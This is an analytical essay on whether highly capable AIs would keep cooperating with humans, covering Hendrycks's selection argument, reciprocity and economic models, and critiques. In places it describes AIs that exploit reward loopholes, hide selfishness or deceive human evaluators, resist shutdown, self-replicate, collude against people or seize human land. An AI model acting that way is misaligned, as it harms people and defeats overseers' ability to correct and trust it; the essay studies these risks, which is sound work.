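# Would AIs keep cooperating with people who have nothing to offer them?

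## What is the argument that AIs will stop cooperating with people?

Reciprocity, the exchange of help for help, accounts for much of the cooperation between people who are not relatives. A shopkeeper and a regular customer, for example, don't need to like each other to treat each other fairly, because each expects to gain from the next visit. But reciprocity might not survive a very large difference in ability. If AIs could one day do everything that people do, only better and faster, people might have nothing to offer that would make helping them worthwhile for the AIs.

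Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs are, by default, on course to stop cooperating with people. His main argument has two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He discusses reciprocity only afterwards, in reply to the objection that selection also produced vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry neighbours, and people who help strangers at their own expense, so one might expect it to produce helpful AIs too. Hendrycks answers that most of the mechanisms behind such cooperation would leave people out. He tells readers that they may skip this part. A flaw in it would reopen the objection but would not refute either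 premise.

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it pursues its own interests and spread with little regard for people. He uses the word to describe behaviour, without implying any feeling or motive. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker without a job can count as selfish, even if it has no notion of what a human is. An AI that is generous to other AIs but ignores people also counts. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of the word, which makes the conclusion easier to reach.

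### Selection without biology

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention, or inheritance), and some variants must survive and spread better than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so selection can also act on things like web browsers. In Hendrycks's example, Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology underneath Chrome. In an appendix, he adds a refinement from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that the trait in question must itself help to cause the difference in copying. The argument about AIs therefore requires that selfishness helps an AI to spread,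 not just that it turns up in AIs that spread for other reasons.

AIs seem to meet the conditions for natural selection easily. They vary because firms and armies want different systems for different jobs and set different limits on them. They retain traits from earlier models because developers copy a model, train it further for a new task, or reuse its architecture and data when they build a new one. Users also adopt some models and drop others. How strong this selection is remains an open question, and Hendrycks's answer relies on competition.

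Hendrycks tells a story, labelled as fiction, of how this might happen. A company begins by checking everything its AI produces. After months or years without a correction, it drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Rivals must do the same or lose business. Some also loosen the rules, replacing an instruction not to break the law with an instruction not to get caught, and the AI under the looser rule will tend to do better because it has more options. Military competition can add even more pressure. In Hendrycks's example, commanders may well accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they are certain to lose the war without them.

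People make the choices at every step of this process, as they do when breeding dogs, but Hendrycks thinks the difference from natural selection matters little. If a developer picks the most competitive model because a rival would otherwise win, competition is driving the choice, whatever the developer would have preferred. People dispute whether this kind of selection would favour AIs that neglect people, but the reciprocity argument can be made without that claim.

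### When returning a favour pays

Direct reciprocity means helping a partner because one expects that partner to return the help later. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because third parties reward a reputation for being helpful. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency.

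The condition under which direct reciprocity pays takes only a few lines to derive. Two players meet repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *w* of another. Helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the partner. The average number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *w*). Suppose that one player follows the strategy called tit-for-tat: help in the first round, and afterwards do whatever the partner did last time. If the partner does the same, both help in every round, and each collects *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in all. If the partner never helps, it receives *b* once, at no cost, and nothing afterwards, because tit-for-tat stops helping too. Returning the favour is therefore the better course when

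(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and cancelling the *b* that appears on each leaves

*wb* > *c*

A population of reciprocators can hold out against a defector if the benefit of a partner's help (*b*), multiplied by the chance of meeting again (*w*), is greater than the cost of helping (*c*). Nowak writes this rule as *w* > *c*/*b*. The conditions for a few reciprocators to take over a population of defectors are somewhat stricter.

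With *w* = 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average, and *c* = 1, cooperation holds if the partner's help is worth 5, because *wb* is then 4.5. A reciprocator gains 40 over the whole relationship, while someone who takes the first favour and never returns it gains 5. If the partner's help is worth only 0.5, *wb* is 0.45 and cooperation fails, because the reciprocator loses 5 while the defector gains 0.5. Since *w* cannot exceed 1, help worth less than *c* can never sustain an exchange, however often the parties meet or however long they expect to know each other.

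The derivation gives both players the same *b* and *c*. That would not be true of a person and a very capable AI, so the condition has to hold for each of them separately. Suppose the AI's help is worth 5 to the person, the person's help is worth 0.5 to the AI, and helping costs each of them 1. The condition then holds for the person (4.5 against 1), who has reason to keep cooperating indefinitely, but not for the AI (0.45 against 1). The person can't change this by reciprocating faithfully, because the only penalty available is to withdraw help worth 0.5 to the AI, and the AI saves 1 by withholding its own help.

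A more general model supports this. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied repeated games in which each player receives a regular income and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divides the proceeds equally. Full cooperation can be stable only if every player would lose more from the others' future withdrawal than they would gain by holding back now. This condition fails for a player who has nearly all the income, so cooperation becomes impossible. If two players are equally productive, with a productivity factor of 1.6 and a 0.9 chance of another round, full cooperation can be stable only if the richer has at most 3.6 times the income of the poorer. A richer player who is also more productive can be much further ahead before cooperation breaks down, because they get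 more back from their own contributions. In the researchers' online experiment with human players, total payoffs were highest when the more productive player also had the larger income. Reciprocity can therefore survive inequality, but it fails when the weaker party's contribution no longer matters to the stronger one, which is the situation Hendrycks predicts.

### The step to AIs

The passage on reciprocity in Hendrycks's 2023 paper follows the logic of the inequality without writing it down. Helping someone takes the place of pursuing one's own goals, so reciprocity justifies it only if the return is worth more. AIs about as capable as a person might get enough in return for helping people. Once AIs are far more capable than any person, Hendrycks expects them to find little benefit in working with people. Their help would still be valuable to one another, so reciprocity could still develop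 among AIs, but people would have little to offer in return and would end up "left out in the cold".

Hendrycks compares people to ravens. Humans often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because they have no strong reciprocal relationship with them. The argument predicts indifference rather than hatred, and the comparison illustrates this well. Indifference can still be harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks notes that most people have no wish to hurt gorillas, yet gorillas face extinction because their needs conflict with human ones. The comparison with ravens is weaker as evidence for the argument, because humans never had a working exchange with ravens that later lapsed, whereas AIs now depend on people for nearly everything and would have to outgrow that dependence. The inequality also includes the cost of cooperating. If helping people had almost no cost to an AI,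 even a tiny benefit in return could justify it. Hendrycks therefore needs the value of human help to fall further than the cost of earning it, which is open to doubt.

The argument does not require AIs to calculate whether helping is to their advantage. Hendrycks remarks that reciprocity can also work when helping selectively has become a cultural expectation, a genetic disposition or a learned habit. The inequality can be read as a rule for an agent that reasons about its own advantage, or as a description of which habits spread in a population. Nowak's biology uses the second reading, with costs and benefits measured in fitness. An AI that reasons about its advantage could stop helping people as soon as it noticed that helping was no longer to its advantage. A habit of helping would last until selection had removed it, which takes time and rivals without the habit. Hendrycks mentions both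 what "a rational agent" would do and dispositions within a few sentences, and he does not say whether he means that AIs would decide to stop cooperating or that selection would remove the habit.

In his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks adds that a person may need several hours to return a favour that another AI could return in seconds. Exchanges with people would then tend to lose out to exchanges among AIs. If a person took three hours and an AI ten seconds, an AI could complete about a thousand exchanges with other AIs while it waited for one human reply. But this assumes that waiting keeps the AI from doing other things. The 2023 paper describes AIs as able to handle thousands of inputs at once, and a slow partner would hold up such a system much less than it would a person.

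The same argument covers trade, which the textbook treats as a form of direct reciprocity: if Alice makes wine and Bob makes cheese, each acquires a selfish stake in the other's welfare. Hendrycks (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects that stake to erode as AIs advance, and sums up the case against both kinds of reciprocity as "no upside to reciprocating with humans". That does not follow for indirect reciprocity, where the reward comes from onlookers, not the recipient. Nowak's condition is that *q*, the chance of knowing someone's reputation, must exceed *c*/*b*, and this does not depend on the recipient's ability to repay. People with nothing to offer could still benefit if AIs rewarded each other for kindness to people. Hendrycks gives no separate reason to think that they would not.

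### Kinship, groups and moral reasoning

Reciprocity is only one source of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether others could replace it. One is kin selection, which favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, it favours helping when *rb* > *c*, meaning that relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. (The 2023 paper reverses the inequality; the textbook states it correctly.) Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins, so the benefit to a cousin must be more than eight times the cost to the helper. People and AIs share almost no inherited information, so *r* is close to zero and hardly any benefit would be large enough. Hendrycks observes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that this has not helped cows much. Between two copies of one model, *r* might be close to 1, so kin selection among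 AIs would lead them to favour one another.

Group selection, the idea that groups of cooperators outcompete groups of defectors, has a similar problem. A group of AIs alone would do better than a mixed group of AIs and people, unless the people contributed something. Selection between groups also tends to make them hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop but brutally attack other troops, and AIs that treated one another as members of their group might treat people as outsiders.

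Hendrycks also argues that we shouldn't count on wiser AIs being more moral. Their morality could guarantee human safety only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them will act on them. He grants that each may be true but doubts that anyone should stake humanity on all three. An AI that tried to maximise total pleasure might decide that people take up too much space and energy. One that followed Kant might refrain from lying to people or killing them but still not care whether their lives went well. This is a sound reason not to rely on AIs being moral, but it is a weaker result than the one about kinship, because it shows that morality might fail to protect people without giving any reason to expect that it will.

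### What Hendrycks would do instead

He prefers mechanisms that people would have to build. The first is incentives, meaning training objectives that reward good conduct. He admits that AIs exploit loopholes in them, as when an AI in a boat-racing game ran up points by circling the same three targets and never finished the course. The second is a built-in conscience, a separate module that would examine the actions open to an AI and remove the unacceptable ones, so that good behaviour does not depend on someone watching. The third is institutions, including regulation and international agreements to reduce competition between firms and between states. They would also include what he calls an AI Leviathan, a coalition of cooperating AIs that would act against any AI that tries to dominate the rest.

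Hendrycks recognizes that AIs able to restrain a rogue AI could also collude against people. The coalition must therefore stay in some kind of symbiosis with people, yet he concedes that "there isn't much that humans can offer to advanced AIs". Lopsided partnerships do exist in nature, but even in these both sides can supply something the other needs. Algae living in corals hand over as much as 90% of the organic material they make, and in return they get shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. Hendrycks suggests designing AIs so that they cannot function properly unless people are doing well, which would give people something to offer. He expects evolution to eventually produce AIs that get around this dependence, and recommends the design mainly as a way to gain time.

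## Will people have nothing to offer, and must AIs be repaid to help?

A common reply to the suggestion that advanced AIs might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants, a better-known comparison than Hendrycks's ravens. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, argues that ants do have useful services to offer. They could clear build-up from pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, guard crops against other insects and carry glue into tiny cracks. People can't take these services by force, since killing the ants yields little more than their dirt and some crumbs. Paying the ants would be cheap. A million of them eat about 2 kg of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and Grace allows $5 to draw them away from foraging, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. She estimates that a colony of meat ants could move about 70 grams a day, based on how long it needs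 to strip a carcass. That is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

Grace thinks trade with ants fails because people can't tell ants what they want or promise them something in return, and because an ant may not remember a bargain five minutes later. Even a crude message would let both sides gain, such as telling ants that they will find honey in the garden if they leave the kitchen and be poisoned if they stay. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

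This is a good reply to the claim that a large gap in power makes trade pointless, but a weaker one to Hendrycks, as Grace partly concedes. Ants can do many things people can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything people can. At that point people would be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people. Grace adds that AIs might become very powerful well before then, which would leave people with niche uses for a while.

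Communication may not be enough either. People communicate fairly well with dogs and horses and reward them with food, but the owner decides the work and the reward. People bred dogs from wolves to get a more obliging animal, and they kept far fewer horses once motor vehicles could do the same work. An AI that could take what it wanted from people, or build a machine to do their work, would have similar options.

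### What an hour of human work would be worth

Someone who is worse at everything can still have something to sell. The economist David Ricardo explained why with the idea of comparative advantage: the producer who gives up the least of other goods to make something has the comparative advantage in making it. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of food or 50 engineering designs, while a person can make 2 units of food or a tenth of a design. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a design for each unit of food it makes, while the person gives up only a twentieth. If the person spends an hour making 2 units of food for the AI, the AI saves 72 seconds, which is long enough to finish one design. The AI could pay the person half the value of that design and still gain, and the person would earn five times what they could from an hour of designing.

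The same arithmetic limits the person's wage. An hour of their work replaces a fiftieth of an hour of AI work, so nobody would pay more for it than that fiftieth costs. If an hour of AI work costs $5, the limit is 10 cents. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI work costs $1,000, the limit is $20.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) argues that computing power might stay scarce enough to keep human wages high. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor forgoes $1,000, so the human doctor gets the work. Some readers objected that computing would become very cheap. Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer, and that the new wealth would bid up the value of AI's best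 uses. He therefore expects the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else to keep rising.

But the wage limit also depends on how much computing power it takes to replace the person, and AI is becoming more efficient. The research group Epoch AI, in a report listed under *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the figure may not apply to nursing or plumbing. If the computing power needed to replace a worker falls faster than the value of computing power rises, the limit on that worker's wage falls.

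In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. In the long run, a person's hourly wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replicate an hour of their work in the most computationally demanding task they can do. Restrepo finds that the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant level, contrary to Smith's expectation that the opportunity cost will keep rising. Output grows with the supply of computing power while wages stay below their limit, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If each of several billion human brains performs at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and computers eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>, people would supply roughly one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total.

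Restrepo explains why AIs would not specialize in some essential tasks and leave the rest to people. The economy can keep growing only if all essential work expands, and the supply of human labour is fixed, so computing power has to move into every essential task. People might keep work that is less essential, such as hospitality and live performance, but they would be paid less than it would cost to automate it.

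A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo proves that in his model total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they choose to work in the AI economy instead, their work must be worth at least as much there. The food example gives the same result. When an AI hour costs $5, a unit of food costs 5 cents, and the person's 10 cents buys 2 units, which is what an hour of their own farming would produce. When an AI hour costs $1,000, food costs $10 a unit and the person's $20 again buys 2 units.

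The result changes once food also needs land. Suppose data centres compete for farmland until the land for each unit of food costs $1. With AI time at $5 an hour, food costs $1.05 a unit. The person's hour still saves only 10 cents of AI time, which buys less than a tenth of a unit. An employer still gains by hiring the person for less than 10 cents an hour, but the person cannot live on that. With AI time at $1,000 an hour, food would cost $11 a unit and the $20 wage would buy 1.8 units. Gains from trade can therefore persist while wages fall below subsistence. Scarce computing power protects people only if it is scarce compared with the land and energy they need.

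Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if a zone without AI has to compete for other finite resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also notes that people own these resources and would collect the income from them. Responding to him in *Discussion*, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would benefit. They mention rare earth minerals as a possible limit, and note that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

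In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) treats AIs as additional labour in an economy with a fixed supply of land. He models output as *Y* = *A L*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *W* is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. The wage is the output added by one more unit of labour. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *n* while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>. With *c* = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion would halve it. Better technology can offset this for a long time, but Barnett expects innovation to run into physical limits eventually. In an economy of humans alone, starvation would reduce the supply of labour and push wages back up to subsistence. If AIs can replace people, wages could fall to the cost of running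 an AI, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages only, and people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

Wages can also fall sharply without anyone losing a job. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers stayed employed after AI firms entered the market, but specialists' wages fell from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 because the AIs made human skills less scarce. Employment would therefore be a poor measure of how much people still have to offer.

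People may be needed for physical work longer than for cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's framework so that physical and cognitive tasks require different amounts of computation, on the grounds that perception and movement often take far more than logic. If physical tasks require enough computation, people could go on doing them for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply of computing power stops growing. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that human labour would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A 13-fold annual fall would shorten that period considerably, if it extended to such tasks.

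### What helping would cost

In the condition *wb* > *c*, the cost may fall along with the benefit, because a more capable AI may need less time to help. In the food example, an hour of the person's farming saves the AI 72 seconds. Suppose the AI repays the person with as much design work as they could do in an hour, which takes the AI 7.2 seconds. The exchange is then worthwhile for the AI as long as the chance of another round is greater than one in ten. If the AI became a hundred times faster at everything, the two figures would be 0.72 and 0.072 seconds, and the threshold would still be one in ten. The price of AI time makes no difference either, because it multiplies both sides.

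Greater ability alone therefore doesn't end reciprocity. Hendrycks's argument depends on some burden of cooperating with people staying high as AIs improve. Negotiating with slow partners and checking their work might be one such burden, but people's need for land and energy is more serious. Even if a faster AI can answer a person's medical question with less effort, that person still needs as much food.

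In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) disputes the idea that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. The request is tiny relative to his fortune, but that gives him no reason to grant it. People could try to pay for the light, but Ricardo's theorem doesn't show that they could make more with it than the AI could. The theorem assumes that both parties continue to exist, and it did not protect horses when their upkeep cost more than their work was worth.

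Smith also discusses horses, and he and Yudkowsky disagree less about the economics than it may seem. Smith argues that comparative advantage protects people only when something limits AI without also limiting people. He thinks computing power may be such a limit, because chip factories are hard to build however much energy is available. He also expects governments to stop data centres from taking the energy and land that people need. Yudkowsky is writing about AIs that no government could restrain. Even so, his argument works only if the AI has no concern for people at all. If sparing Earth means giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the AI's income, a very slight preference for sparing it would be enough. Yudkowsky grants that the outcome depends on whether the AI wants to spare Earth.

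An AI strong enough to take everything might also hold back out of self-interest. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares an AI that seizes all that people have with one that taxes them and lets them keep producing. Seizure yields *S* at once but only *s* in each later period, because people who lose everything have little reason to work. Taxation yields *T* every period. If δ is the weight that the AI gives to the next period relative to the present one, taxation is the better choice when

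δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they can be backed up and have no natural lifespan. He also argues that an AI with only one opportunity to take might pay in advance, if people threatened to produce no more than they needed for themselves.

But the model assumes that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that living, working people are worth more to the AI than what it could get after ruining them. If the AI could instead get 8 per period from their land without them, seizure would yield more at any value of δ, and a patient AI would gain the most from it. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to defend the value of human output, so his argument fails in the same case as Smith's, when the land is worth more to AIs without people on it.

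### Rewards from third parties

Other AIs could reward an AI for helping people who have nothing to offer, a form of indirect reciprocity. But it is hard to explain why those AIs would care how another AI treats people.

One reason AIs might care how another AI treats people is that they see it as evidence of how it will treat them. An AI that keeps its promises to people who couldn't punish it for breaking them will probably keep its promises to other AIs as well. This only works if treating people well is correlated with treating AIs well. Businesses willingly deal with partners who eat meat, because cruelty to chickens is poor evidence of whether someone will pay an invoice. AIs also might not need the evidence from people if they could inspect one another's records of dealing with AIs.

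AIs might also support a rule against harming less capable agents because newer models will eventually overtake them too. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. But an AI that obeys the rule today doesn't commit later, stronger AIs to obeying it, and they would have to see some advantage in doing so. AIs could also write the rule to protect obsolete AIs but not people.

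Law could make such rewards more dependable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other did, even though both would do better in peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits for harm done to them). Each side could then expect a long series of small, profitable exchanges, which it would lose by attacking. They argue that a bare right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict because it creates no trade. Their commentary for LawAI points out that corporations and states already have contract, property and tort rights, which reduce the risk of conflict between them.

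The proposal seems most useful while people still have plenty to sell, because a right to make contracts gives an AI a reason for peace only if the AI wants something people can supply. Property law might help more, because people can own land and shares without being productive. AIs that hold property would also benefit from secure ownership, and if they let one owner lose everything, they would weaken the rule that protects them all.

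Voluntary exchange under law has served humans well, but it has done very little for orangutans, who can't take part in it and have lost much of their forest to those who can. Unlike orangutans, people can negotiate, sign contracts and go to court. That makes them easier to include in a legal system shared with AIs, but it doesn't ensure that AIs would gain by including them. AIs could agree to respect one another's property and divide up everyone else's. Owners can also lose their land through legal sales if the buyers are much better at bargaining. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which AIs disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital, perhaps in a conflict over energy, land or minerals. Human incomes would then depend on what the AIs chose to allow, and could be zero.

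### Kindness without a return

AIs might also help people without any reward. Natural selection produces dispositions, and a disposition that evolved because it was beneficial can also lead to behaviour that isn't. People spend money on sick pets, support wildlife reserves and campaign against factory farms, though few of these animals will do anything in return. Hendrycks's discussion of reciprocity doesn't explain this, because it covers only which kinds of help benefit the helper overall, not what else the underlying dispositions might produce.

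Something similar could happen with AIs. If they learned to help people while people were still useful, the habit might persist, especially if laws and institutions from that time reinforced it. AIs might also develop concern for one another that extends to people, as human sympathy extends to other mammals. This is more plausible for AIs than for a randomly chosen mind because language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of sympathy for the weak, and developers then train them to help users. But such training can instead produce an AI that seeks people's approval without caring about their welfare.

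The treatment of animals also suggests that such concern may not go very far. Societies that care for dogs also keep chickens in factory farms and clear forests with little regard for what lives there. People are kindest to animals when kindness takes little sacrifice or the animal is appealing, and they often put their own needs first when the two conflict. An AI with the resources that Yudkowsky imagines would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, so even a weak and partial kindness might be enough. If many AIs were competing for limited land and energy, sparing people would take a much larger sacrifice, and the kindness would have to be stronger.

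## Does natural selection favour AIs that stop helping people?

Hendrycks argues, without a mathematical model, that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not used a model, given that evolutionary biology and economics are full of them and the conclusion was very extreme.

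Cowen wanted any model to include two things. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few employers look for ruthless assistants, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. Second, people can offer AIs the kind of contract they offer one another, which ties an agent's reward to its work. An AI might shirk a little under such a contract, but if it shirked altogether, people would stop investing in it and it would not spread. Both points depend on people deciding which AIs get copied. Pleasing people is also different from benefiting them, and Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread.

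### Breeding tame AIs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, so dogs are mostly meek and obedient. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AIs are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then predicts the selfishness that is typical only of blind selection.

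They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AIs to be lethal. The outcome depends on what the breeders want, which is mostly obedience to themselves. An AI that obeys its owner and puts a thousand other people out of work would seem tame, but could still count as selfish in Hendrycks's sense.

Hendrycks answers that competition leaves the breeders little choice, and that once AIs run the projects that develop new AIs, people will lose their influence over the next generation as well. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, exposed security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a popular summary of the paper, extends this to arms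 races, arguing that no government wants weapons that turn on their makers. But an airline disaster harms the airline's own customers, while a company's AI may harm people who have never bought anything from it. Those people's safety depends much more on regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

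Breeders also have to recognize the trait they want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can test only the outward behaviour of complex AIs, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But an AI, unlike a dog, might work out what the breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI could hide its selfishness, but object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A second formal model may avoid this objection. In Harris (2026), *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, AIs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each design gets. If fooling human judges brings an AI more computing power, selection favours deception along with capability,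 even if no AI starts with a selfish motive. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AIs that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Such AIs could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off, which would be a grave danger. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Müller and his co-authors draw a similar line between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. They disagree with Boudry mainly about how close ecosystem scenarios are. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. Boudry still considers today's AIs fully domesticated, but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

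### Helping as insurance

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world. He supposed they would still "treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model of the sort that Cowen requested to work out when selection would favour machines that treat people kindly, as Butler expected.

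In the model, lineages of AI systems compete. A lineage is a group of systems with the same inherited policy, such as one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which currently takes between three months and a year. Each copy earns resources and can either spend them all on making more copies or spend a fraction *c* on a service to people, such as public-health work. The inherited policy is the probability that a copy helps, so it is also the share of the lineage's copies that help in any generation.

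In an ordinary generation, copies that help people leave fewer successors. But with probability *p*, all the copies in a generation fail at once, perhaps because they share weights, hardware or a power supply. They then need someone to restore them. People restore a copy that helped with probability *s* and a copy that didn't with probability 1 − *s*, so they always tell the two apart if *s* is 1 and restore copies at random if *s* is 1/2.

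Butler's reasoning fails in the random case. Suppose one lineage spends a tenth of its resources on keeping people healthy, and healthier people repair more AIs. Rival lineages get the same repairs without spending anything on people's health. After ten ordinary generations, the helpful lineage is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of the size of a rival that started equally large, and a failure does not close the gap. Selection will favour lineages that do nothing for people, even if every lineage depends on people completely.

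Targeted restoration changes this because it makes helping a form of insurance. Suppose that *p* = 0.05, *c* = 0.10, people never misjudge a copy, each restored copy has one successor, and AIs can't restore themselves. Over twenty generations with one failure, a lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure and then dies out. A lineage that always helps survives the failure intact, but its growth factor is only 0.9 of the maximum in the other nineteen generations. It ends up at 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or about 14%, of the size it could have reached with no failure and no helping. A lineage that helps half the time loses half its copies in the failure, but its growth factor is 0.95 of the maximum otherwise. It ends up at 0.5 × 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 19%, of that size and outgrows both others.

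Half turns out to be the best share in this case. If *f* is the share of copies that help, the part of the lineage's average logarithmic growth that depends on *f* is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

This is greatest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. Helping is worth more when failures are common and less when it takes up more resources. Lo and Zhao's full result for restoration without other rewards subtracts two terms from this:

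*f*<sup>∗</sup> = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/*r*

Here *f*<sup>∗</sup> is the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours, limited to between 0 and 1, and *r* = 2*s* − 1 measures how far people's restoration favours the helpful copies. The first subtraction reflects the unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake. The second reflects the AIs' own capacity to restore themselves, *h*<sub>A</sub>, compared with the human capacity, *h*<sub>H</sub>. With *p* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10 as before, the formula gives these shares:

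| People's accuracy (*s*) | No self-repair | *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> = 0.25 | *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Even with perfect accuracy, the share reaches zero when *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> is about 0.53. At that point, people are still almost twice as good as AIs at restoring AIs. Helpfulness can therefore disappear long before people have nothing to offer, which is worse than Hendrycks's argument suggests.

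The model is more favourable to people in another respect, because they don't have to be better or cheaper than AIs at any ordinary work, as long as they are still able to work after a failure that has disabled the AIs. The result also depends heavily on how much AIs give up by helping. If *c* fell to 0.05, selection would favour helping all the time when people judged perfectly and AIs couldn't repair themselves, and some helping would survive until the AIs' capacity slightly exceeded the human one. But the model includes only repairs by people and a lineage's repairs of itself. If a rival lineage on different hardware could do the repairs, people would lose much of this advantage.

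People could also reward helpful AIs in ordinary times, with data, hardware or money. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what a copy normally earns, selection favours helping all the time once *rB* is at least *c*. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, except that *r* measures accuracy instead of relatedness. In the example, perfectly targeted rewards worth 10% of a copy's earnings would be enough, even if failures were very rare.

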